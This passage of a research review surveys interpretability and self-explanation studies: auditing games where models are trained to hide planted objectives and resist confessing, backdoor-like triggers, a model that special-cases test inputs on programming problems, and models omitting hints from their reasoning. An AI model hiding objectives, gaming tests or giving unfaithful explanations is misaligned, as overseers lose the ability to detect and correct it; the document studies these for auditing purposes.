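The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because altering the prompt would run the experiment the predictor was meant to forecast, and altering the activations would nearly do the same. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods that identify causes by intervening.

All three tools also depend on activations. The link between a parameter name and an error may lie in how the model's components process information, and a tool would then need to examine the model's weights or trace its circuits to find it. Or the activations may contain the link, and current tools may fail to express it.

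Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without testing them. If 0.81 is close to the limit, even an excellent tool couldn't add much. Models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict how edits affect their own behavior scored about the same as Opus on these claims, which is weak evidence that the limit isn't much higher.

The behaviors were also fairly simple and frequent, and each had a cause that a single edit could isolate. Anthropic uses such tools in its published reports on new models to study more complicated behavior, often where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that these tools provide only suggestive evidence about causes.

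### Finding behaviors that researchers planted

These tools had looked more promising in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and challenge others to discover it. Marks et al. introduced this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model whose hidden objective was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. According to Fraser-Taliente et al., the model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

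*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden aim. In a later version with AI agents instead of people, a sparse autoencoder helped only when its training data included the documents about the invented study, so it may have worked mainly as a way of searching those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a natural-language autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. Agents that used it could identify the hidden aim without access to the model's training data, but a sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text didn't help. The natural-language autoencoder helped agents recognize what the individual preferences had in common, because its descriptions linked a behavior such as adding chocolate to known reward-model biases. It did not significantly increase the number of preferences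 they found.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if at least one was right.

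Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models trained on conversations. When the models had the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did 3 to 4 points worse than agents that could only chat with the model.

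The most successful tool had another language model write the beginnings of many texts, which the target model continued without the usual chat format. This tool didn't look inside the target. Agents with it succeeded 58.0 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for agents that could only chat.

Results varied widely between cases. One model was skeptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. Agents discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the text-continuation tool.

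### Why a planted behavior can be easier to see

Training a model on a narrow topic can leave signs of that topic in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after the narrow training, and calculated for each of the first five tokens:

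average difference = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They translated this difference into related words and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. In one case, they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the difference added, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

An agent with access to this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of 33 models. The best agent without it, which could send 50 prompts to the models before and after training, did so for 39 percent. The researchers found few or no such signs when they examined ordinary chat training, which covers many topics.

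They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time, even where they are irrelevant. In support of this, removing the difference from the activations made models worse at predicting the narrow training text and, for two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the tools did better in auditing games than in their own experiment. A planted behavior can appear in the activations as a concept that nothing in the conversation accounts for. For example, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its answer but appear nowhere in the prompt. In the randomNum case, the names max and min are already in the prompt, so detecting them would reveal nothing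 unusual.

### The same behavior after different training

If narrow training is the problem, mixing in unrelated text should make planted behaviors more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated sample for every ten on the topic greatly reduced the signs of narrow training in the activations, but one of their three models became noticeably worse at learning the planted facts.

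Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing in unrelated data was much less reliable. They trained small models to have three harmless behaviors: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each behavior, they compared seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the behavior about equally often. Across eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles substantially less successful in two, more successful in two, and about as successful in four.

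How the model acquired the behavior mattered more. When the researchers planted a behavior by altering part of the data in the model's original preference training, oracles identified it only 10.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 41.1 percent across all seven methods. The researchers also trained new models on the responses of models that already had the behavior. Oracles identified the behavior in these new models 16.3 percent of the time on average, although the new models showed it about as often as the originals. This may be because the new models learned it from ordinary-looking responses instead of unusual training text.

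The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But the study shows that whether the tools find a planted behavior depends heavily on how the researchers planted it. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the behavior. A suitable version may not exist for behavior that arises during a model's normal development.

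### Suggesting a cause and confirming it

Researchers who use these tools can reasonably object that CHIVE tests the tools on the wrong task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural-language autoencoders mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. They advise looking for general themes and giving more weight to statements that recur across several tokens, because the descriptions contain false details.

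The researchers' best example involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one conversation Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user brought up vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while the responses had not, and they found such examples in the training data. An activation oracle might not have helped, because someone would first have had to think to ask it about the user's native language.

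Karvonen and colleagues reply that suggesting a hypothesis is usually the easy part. They took four cases from the same paper and described the behavior without its cause. They then asked two models that predated the paper, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses, ten times each. In every case, both models had the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The researchers expect a leading model to find a roughly correct explanation for most unexpected behaviors within 10 to 100 guesses. The hard part would then be identifying the right guess, and the tools did not help with that.

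There are only four cases, and two are weak evidence for either side. One concerned a model that plans its rhymes before writing a line of poetry. Other researchers had already reported this in an earlier Claude model, so Opus may have read about it. In the other, a model kept giving a wrong answer to a math problem even though its calculations were right. Before using the tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorized the wrong answer.

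The language-switching case is more informative. Opus 4.1's first guess was the published cause in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5's first guess was the published cause in only 3 of 10, and in another 4 the cause was not among its first three guesses. So the tool may have saved the researchers some time, even though they could have thought of the cause without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues argue the opposite, that checking a hypothesis is easy and thinking of the right one among many possibilities is hard. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder detected features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating.

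The two groups are describing different situations. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding must consider a vast range of behaviors, so even a vague hint about the topic can be useful. CHIVE's predictor starts with the behavior and a possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still help with finding hidden behaviors or scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

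## Does a model explain its own choices better than an outsider does?

A model may have information about its own choices that an outsider couldn't learn from its responses. Researchers call this privileged access. Self-explanations help predict some kinds of answers, but another model's explanation of the same answer helps almost as much. Self-explanations from models without special training haven't helped predict unexpected behavior in real conversations.

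### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested their 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets. Each model explained its answer to the first question in a pair, and the predictors guessed its answer to the second. Six datasets contain short records from which the model predicts an outcome, such as whether an employee will quit, and the seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

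The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. They closed 11.0 percent of the gap to perfect prediction for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, and 36.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B, another small one. The figure was 34.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 28.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These differences between models are smaller than the difference between moral dilemmas and questions about diabetes.

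Very small models seem to explain themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, more capable models weren't reliably better. Within the Qwen family, explanations became more helpful with each increase in size. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before answering helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but didn't help GPT-5.2.

Explanations improved accuracy more when the model reported higher confidence. They added 11.9 points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. However, the model's high-confidence answers were correct only 57 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for its low-confidence answers.

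### Swapping in another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help predict a model's behavior, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and left out predictors related to the models involved.

The first two columns of figures show how much of the gap to perfect prediction the explanations closed. The last is calculated from them.

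| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage of own, in points | Share of the gain that remains after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, probably not by chance, but the advantage is small. The predictors were right about 72 percent of the time without an explanation, so an advantage of 4.3 points means roughly one more correct prediction in 80, and an advantage of 1.7 points means one in 200. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from having a competent explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it.

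In one case from the remaining tenth, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had been at the company longer and had more education, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors expected this change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did after reading Claude's.

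The advantage can't come entirely from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and that the other model never saw, because the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage. So did GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

However, the swap test compares the target model with a poorly informed outsider. The other model was explaining its own answer and had no information about how the target answers other questions. The target could therefore do better without observing anything about its own processing. If GPT-5.2 generally gives a lot of weight to how long someone has been in a job, it will probably mention this whenever it thinks about such a case, including when it writes an explanation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. To establish this, they would need to compare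 self-explanations with explanations from an outsider that had studied many of the target's answers.

### No help with unexpected behavior

Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations on the behaviors that CHIVE found, mostly in real conversations. They asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did. Five predictors then judged, with and without the explanation, whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behavior. Explanations from the untrained models did not consistently help any of the predictors.

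The choice of predictors can't easily explain why these results differ from Mayne and colleagues'. Strong predictors gain less from explanations, but Karvonen and colleagues' predictors included Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller than a Gemma model that gained 11 points in Mayne and colleagues' study. The choice of target can't explain the difference either, because Qwen3-8B was a target in both studies and its explanations closed 29 percent of the gap on Mayne and colleagues' questions.

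The tasks are the more likely reason, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient record contains about ten facts, and the second question changes at most two of them, so an explanation that discusses the main facts has a good chance of covering the change. In a conversation, the cause could be any phrase in a long prompt. CHIVE also selects behaviors that surprised Claude Opus 4.6, many of them mistakes. A model that misstates a function's range because of its parameter names probably doesn't know it has made a mistake, so it is unlikely to explain it well.

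Mayne and colleagues found some evidence that their results depend on the task. They also tried written questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. Explanations closed 9.4 percent of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 35 percent for both in the main experiment. The lower figures may be due to the subject rather than the format, since explanations were also least helpful for moral dilemmas.

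Self-explanations can help predict a model's behavior on tasks that don't involve tables of facts. In Hong and Roth's study, they helped language models predict a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, partly by making the predictors less likely to expect the model to repeat its first answer. When GPT-4 had answered the original question wrongly, its explanation made predictors 20 to 30 points less likely to expect the same answer to a follow-up question written by a language model.

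Explanations didn't help people on those follow-up questions. Their accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points, depending on which model wrote the questions. They gained 2 to 6 points on follow-ups made by a specific kind of edit, such as adding a relevant fact. With only 100 predictions for each kind, these differences could easily be chance.

### Reasoning, justifications and outside measurements

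A self-explanation can be the reasoning a model writes before it answers or a justification it writes afterward. Studies disagree about which is more useful. Hong and Roth found almost no difference in usefulness for general-knowledge questions. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave in their responses helped more than their reasoning, which was over five times as long and may have made the relevant points harder to find.

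Hong and Roth found the opposite in their later study of questions about a passage. They compared both with an outsider's explanation, which quoted the sentence that most influenced the target's answer. A separate method identified that sentence by altering parts of the passage and observing how the answer changed. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

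| Target model | Most influential sentence | Justification after the answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.9 | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 4.5 | 22.3 |

An outsider that could experiment on the model explained its answers several times better than the model's own justifications did. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Reasoning still helped most, but it helps produce the answer rather than explaining a choice the model has already made. Most of its benefit also wasn't specific to the target model.

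Hong and Roth's result for quoted sentences depends on how they measured it. They also trained a small model to imitate each target model, with and without the explanations as extra training data. Only the reasoning consistently made the imitation more accurate.

### Training a model to predict itself

If models don't explain their unexpected behavior well by default, training might help. Karvonen and colleagues first tried a simpler task than explanation. After the target model responded to a prompt, they asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behavior, and trained it to answer yes or no according to the edit's measured effect.

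They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions, taken from investigations by Opus. This training could have just passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge, so they had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and trained it on about 40,000 questions from those investigations.

The training carried over to a type of question that neither model had practiced. Each prompt contained a cue, and the model's answer agreed with it. In one test, the cue was the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal story. In the other, it was a hint about the answer to a quiz question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The model had to say whether its answer would have changed without the cue. These are the percentages of cases in which it said yes:

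| Model giving the answer | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Quiz hint mattered | Quiz hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

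Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, so its answers were useless. After training, it usually recognized when an opinion had influenced it, but it still answered yes for about half of the quiz hints that had made no difference. The larger model still rarely answered yes after training. Its AUC improved more than these percentages suggest, because it learned to assign a higher probability to yes when the cue had mattered.

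Both trained models also did better on new CHIVE investigations, including ones based on prompts from an automated tool for provoking misbehavior. They came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. When Karvonen and colleagues included the claims they had filtered out as hard to predict, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus. Training helped most when the cause of the behavior was vague.

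### Training an outsider on the same examples

A model that predicts itself well may have learned its own habits from the training examples, just as an outsider could. To find out whether it also has privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues used a test from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). The test has three steps:

1. Train the target model on examples of its own behavior.
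2. Train a second model on exactly the same examples.
3. Ask both to predict the target's behavior in new cases.

If the self-trained model does better than the cross-trained one, it probably has information that the examples don't contain.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using each in turn as the target. Every model trained on 23,944 examples. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the same held in reverse.

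According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier results with planted hints conflict. Binder and colleagues found no privileged access with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Li, Guo and colleagues did find it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues. Binder and colleagues' null result applies only to hints, and Mayne and colleagues cite the Binder paper as support for privileged access more generally.

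Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the conflict. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only with some models and tasks. Or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can learn to use any inside information. That first stage would be quick when every question is about a hint, but might take far more than 24,000 examples when the questions cover many kinds of behavior.

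The disagreement with Mayne and colleagues is partly about what counts as privileged access. Their outsider had only one answer from the target to go on, while Karvonen and colleagues' outsider had trained on thousands of examples of the target's behavior. Both results could be correct if a model's explanations reveal habits that an outsider could learn, but only with enough data. In that case, self-explanations would mainly be useful for removing the need to collect that data.

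### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, which makes the explanations in its training data out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the trained model describes its old or new behavior.

Qwen3-8B was trained to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed. The correct answers were based on the model's behavior before this training. In one task, the cue was a hint on a quiz question. In another, it was an instruction that framed a personal story as the user's own or someone else's. In the third, it was the user's stated role, which might affect whether the model refused a request. A training penalty discouraged changes to the model's ordinary answers, but some changed anyway.

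Suppose the original model followed a hint and answered A, but would have answered B without it. After training, it answers B either way. An explanation memorized from the training data would still be that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B, while an explanation of the model's current behavior would be that the answer stays B. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fit the new behavior better in 79 percent of cases for quiz hints, 82 percent for personal stories and 63 percent for refusals.

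Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and explanations matched the old behavior better. Guo and colleagues suspect that the examples must stay reasonably close to the model's current behavior throughout training. Even a small penalty was enough. But when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, some results went against this idea, so other factors probably matter too.

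They also looked for a process shared by the answers and explanations. They copied activations from one prompt into another, a few at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the model reads the same quiz question before giving either an answer or an explanation. The higher figure suggests that training with the penalty made the explanation depend more on whatever produces the answer.

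This is evidence that a model can use its own tendencies to answer questions about itself. It is compatible with Karvonen and colleagues' result, because Guo and colleagues compared a model with its former self, not with an outsider trained on the same examples. It may also help explain that result, because models sometimes described their own behavior even when their training examples described a similar model from another family. Llama might therefore predict Qwen partly by considering what Llama would do. If the two models behave alike, this would work well and could hide a real case of privileged access.

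Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty. It kept the model's ordinary behavior almost unchanged but didn't improve the model's predictions about itself. Developers could still use the penalty to add this kind of training to a finished model with little change to how it responds to users.

### Training a model to explain itself

Predicting the effect of an edit has little practical use, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. An explanation could be more useful because it might reveal a cause nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to write CHIVE's findings, including the likely causes, the experiments that supported them, and the ideas the experiments had ruled out.

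The results were mixed. When asked why they had given an answer that agreed with a cue, the untrained models rarely mentioned the cue. After training, Qwen3-8B mentioned it in most cases, whether or not it had mattered. When the cue was the user's opinion, Qwen3-8B mentioned it in 84 percent of cases where it had mattered and 82 percent where it hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B learned to distinguish the two, mentioning the cue in 61 percent and 31 percent of cases respectively. Its accuracy across both kinds of cue rose from 59 to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for Opus, the outsider. Opus said the user's opinion had mattered every time, which is no better than guessing.

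On new CHIVE investigations, the trained models' explanations improved weak predictors' predictions but made strong predictors' predictions worse. The explanations were often wrong, but a weak predictor could still get some useful information from them. A strong predictor already predicted well from the conversation, so wrong explanations could reduce its accuracy more.

The two kinds of training used the same investigations, so the difference probably comes from the task. A yes-or-no question names the edit, and the model only has to judge its effect. To write an explanation, the model also has to pick the right cause from everything in the prompt.

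Karvonen and colleagues note that this test may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be right about the main cause without covering the edit the predictor has to judge. When they looked only at behaviors with a single clear trigger, such as a specific phrase, training did make every model more likely to name that trigger. They treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the answers.

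### Reporting behavior learned in training

A model might also report a general habit it picked up in training, even if it can't explain a particular choice. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studied eight versions of Qwen3-14B. One had no hidden behavior, and the other seven had each been trained to have one, such as replying in French after a rare code word or putting poisonous ingredients in fish recipes.

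Their method trains a small add-on for each model, using the data that gave the model its behavior. It first measures how the model's activations on that data differ from its activations on ordinary prompts, then trains the add-on to reproduce this difference while the model answers general questions about itself. A second part of the training keeps the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it, for instance by replying in French.

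Each model was asked 100 questions about itself, five times each, and a question counted as a success if at least one reply described the behavior. The average success rate was 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for an earlier method that trains one add-on for use on many models. The earlier method was unpredictable, succeeding on every question for a model that inserted French phrases and on none for a model that switched to French entirely.

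The new method also produced fewer false reports. In 29 percent of replies, it described a distinctive behavior that the model didn't have, compared with 59 percent for the earlier method. That rate is still high for an auditor who doesn't know which reports are true. The training may encourage false reports, because the add-on is trained to continue replies that already begin by admitting to something unusual.

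Some evidence suggests that the reports reflect what the model has learned and not just what its training data contains. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French-switching model at five points in its training. The success rate was at most 8 percent until the model had largely learned the behavior, then rose above 50 percent.

Some reports also described behavior beyond the training examples. One model was trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions but then gave false answers more generally. An LLM judge classified 420 of its 500 replies as describing this broader habit, with statements such as "I tend to say things that are not true." But across the models they checked, independent raters agreed with only about 30 percent of the judge's "broad" classifications.

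The main comparison is between two ways of getting a model to report on itself, so it doesn't show whether an outsider that read the same training data would do as well. The method is also partly an outsider's explanation, because researchers identify the relevant difference in the activations and the model then puts it into words.

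## Why do convincing explanations turn out wrong?

People also give convincing but wrong reasons for their choices. According to one influential account in psychology, they don't observe what caused a choice, so they name whatever they think usually causes such choices. Language models seem to do something similar, both when they explain their own choices and when they explain another model's.

### How people explain their choices

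In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The pairs raised the average rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

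People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Some students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. The passage included a description of the baby's messy crib, and 86 percent of these students said the description had increased the emotional impact. Students who read the passage without the description reported the same impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging how plausible a cause is, using theories shared within their culture. If so, an outsider who knows only the basic facts should give the same explanations. They describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported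 how each detail affected each rating. Other women, who hadn't seen the file, estimated the same effects. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Quality | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked the applicant | −0.31 | 0.89 |

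The readers were right about intelligence, where common sense is also right, but the outsiders were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct explanation is evidence of self-observation only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Researchers now apply this standard to language models when they replace a model's explanation with another model's. However, the low correlations in the table are imprecise because each is based on only five details.

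### What people do know

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

More recent data challenge their conclusion. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or movies that differed on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each. The correlations between the reported weights and those that best fit their choices were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. Around half the people in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to 0.75 and 0.82.

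Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for identifying the weights. Their correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies than those of the people who had made the choices. This contradicts the claim that people know no more about their choices than an observer does. Morris and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes together, which only 40 percent of their participants did.

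The two sets of results may be compatible. The homes and movies came with a short list of sensible attributes, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. People choosing stockings had no reason to think about position. People may explain their choices well when the real cause is one of a few obvious candidates, but badly when it is one they would never consider. Similarly, language models' self-explanations help predict their answers about short patient records but not their unexpected behavior in conversations.

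*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that critics expect introspection to reveal the wrong thing. On this view, people can observe the process of deciding, even if they can't observe what caused it. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers' explanations more useful, because predicting which stockings the next person will choose requires knowing about position.

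### Defending a choice nobody made

People who justify a choice they never made can't be describing what caused it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on 50 people who were comparing AI responses. On four trials each, Wu asked them to justify their choice but showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to report the swap 91 percent of the time. One person had rejected an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. When shown that answer as their choice, the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

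Some participants gave justifications that fit the response they had originally chosen, and 40 percent of all participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including in a questionnaire afterward.

Wu also told fifteen LLM judges, in a friendly tone, that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it described A as "focused, clear, and relevant". The model caught the other 99 false statements in the pilot.

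Some judges relied on rereading their reasons to reject the false statement. When its first reply contained only its choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent when the reply included its reasons. Acceptance also rose significantly for three other judges, but six still rejected the statement almost every time.

A judge that accepts a false statement may be going along with the user. When Wu described judges' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the median acceptance rate was 91 percent. Whatever the reason, a model can write a fluent defense of a choice it didn't make, so fluency is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

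### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can also add a cue to a prompt that sways a model's answer, then check whether the model mentions the cue when explaining that answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts with cues favoring a particular answer, such as an attribution to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step reasoning.

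In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hints to two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

Young repeated the test on twelve models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

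A model that leaves a hint out of its answer isn't always confabulating. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the reasoning they wrote before answering and the final answer for words related to it. In 55.4 percent of cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. The shoppers had no such record of what influenced them. Still, a keyword search is an imprecise test, because a model may mention a professor's opinion only to dismiss it.

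The omission matters for predicting behavior, whatever the reason for it, because someone who reads only the final answer would expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

Hint tests can detect only causes that researchers have planted. Mayne and colleagues point out that the tests also become less informative as models improve and are misled by fewer hints.

### The rule against taking active measures

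Nobody planted a cause for GPT-5.2's answers about the self-driving car. GPT-5.2 let the car go straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. That principle implies that the car should always go straight when the numbers are equal, so all five predictors got the next case wrong. In that case, the men and women had swapped places, and GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

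A preference for saving women would explain why they survived both times, but so would choosing at random, which would save them twice a quarter of the time. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each version, so this case alone can't rule out chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance somewhat less likely. Asking both versions many times would help show whether the principle is a false explanation of a consistent preference, with the women nearly always surviving, or of an arbitrary choice that varies.

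The principle is familiar from debates about such dilemmas, so it seems a plausible reason for this type of choice whether or not it caused this one. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this kind of reason.

Explanations after which every predictor was wrong made up about 6 to 15 percent of the total, and only the two smallest of the ten models listed were above 9 percent. To find out which features were involved, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each one:

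relative risk = share of misleading explanations when the feature changed / share when it didn't

If 10 percent of explanations were misleading when a person's education changed and 7 percent when it stayed the same, the relative risk for education would be 10/7, or about 1.4. A value of 1 means that changing the feature made no difference to how often explanations were misleading.

In predicting a person's income, the relative risk of an explanation failing was about 1.0 when sex, race or age changed. It was higher for education, at 1.4 or 1.6 (the study gives both figures), and for occupation, at about 1.3. If models were concealing social bias, we might expect the highest values for sex or race instead. In predicting whether breast cancer would return, the highest value was 1.83, for radiation therapy.

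Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly come from difficulty describing how the model uses relevant facts. The degree of malignancy influenced the breast cancer predictions most, yet its relative risk was close to 1. This counts against the simpler explanation that important features make prediction harder because they change the answer more often. In the moral dilemmas, changes involving social values raised the relative risk slightly, to about 1.1. These relative risks are averages, so they don't rule out a hidden preference in particular cases, such as the one with the car.

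### Explainers that start with what they believe

An outside explainer isn't defending its own choice, but its explanation can still come from prior assumptions about what drives such choices. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated these assumptions from what the data support, using peer reviews of papers submitted to 46 academic conferences.

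They first asked OpenAI's o3-mini what makes one paper appear stronger than another, without showing it any papers, and collected 5,000 answers. They then gave it summaries of 50 pairs of papers whose review scores clearly differed and asked for five hypotheses about the difference. A language model judged which of 5,000 pairs each hypothesis could explain. In each later round, they showed o3-mini pairs that no hypothesis had explained yet, and it proposed five new hypotheses.

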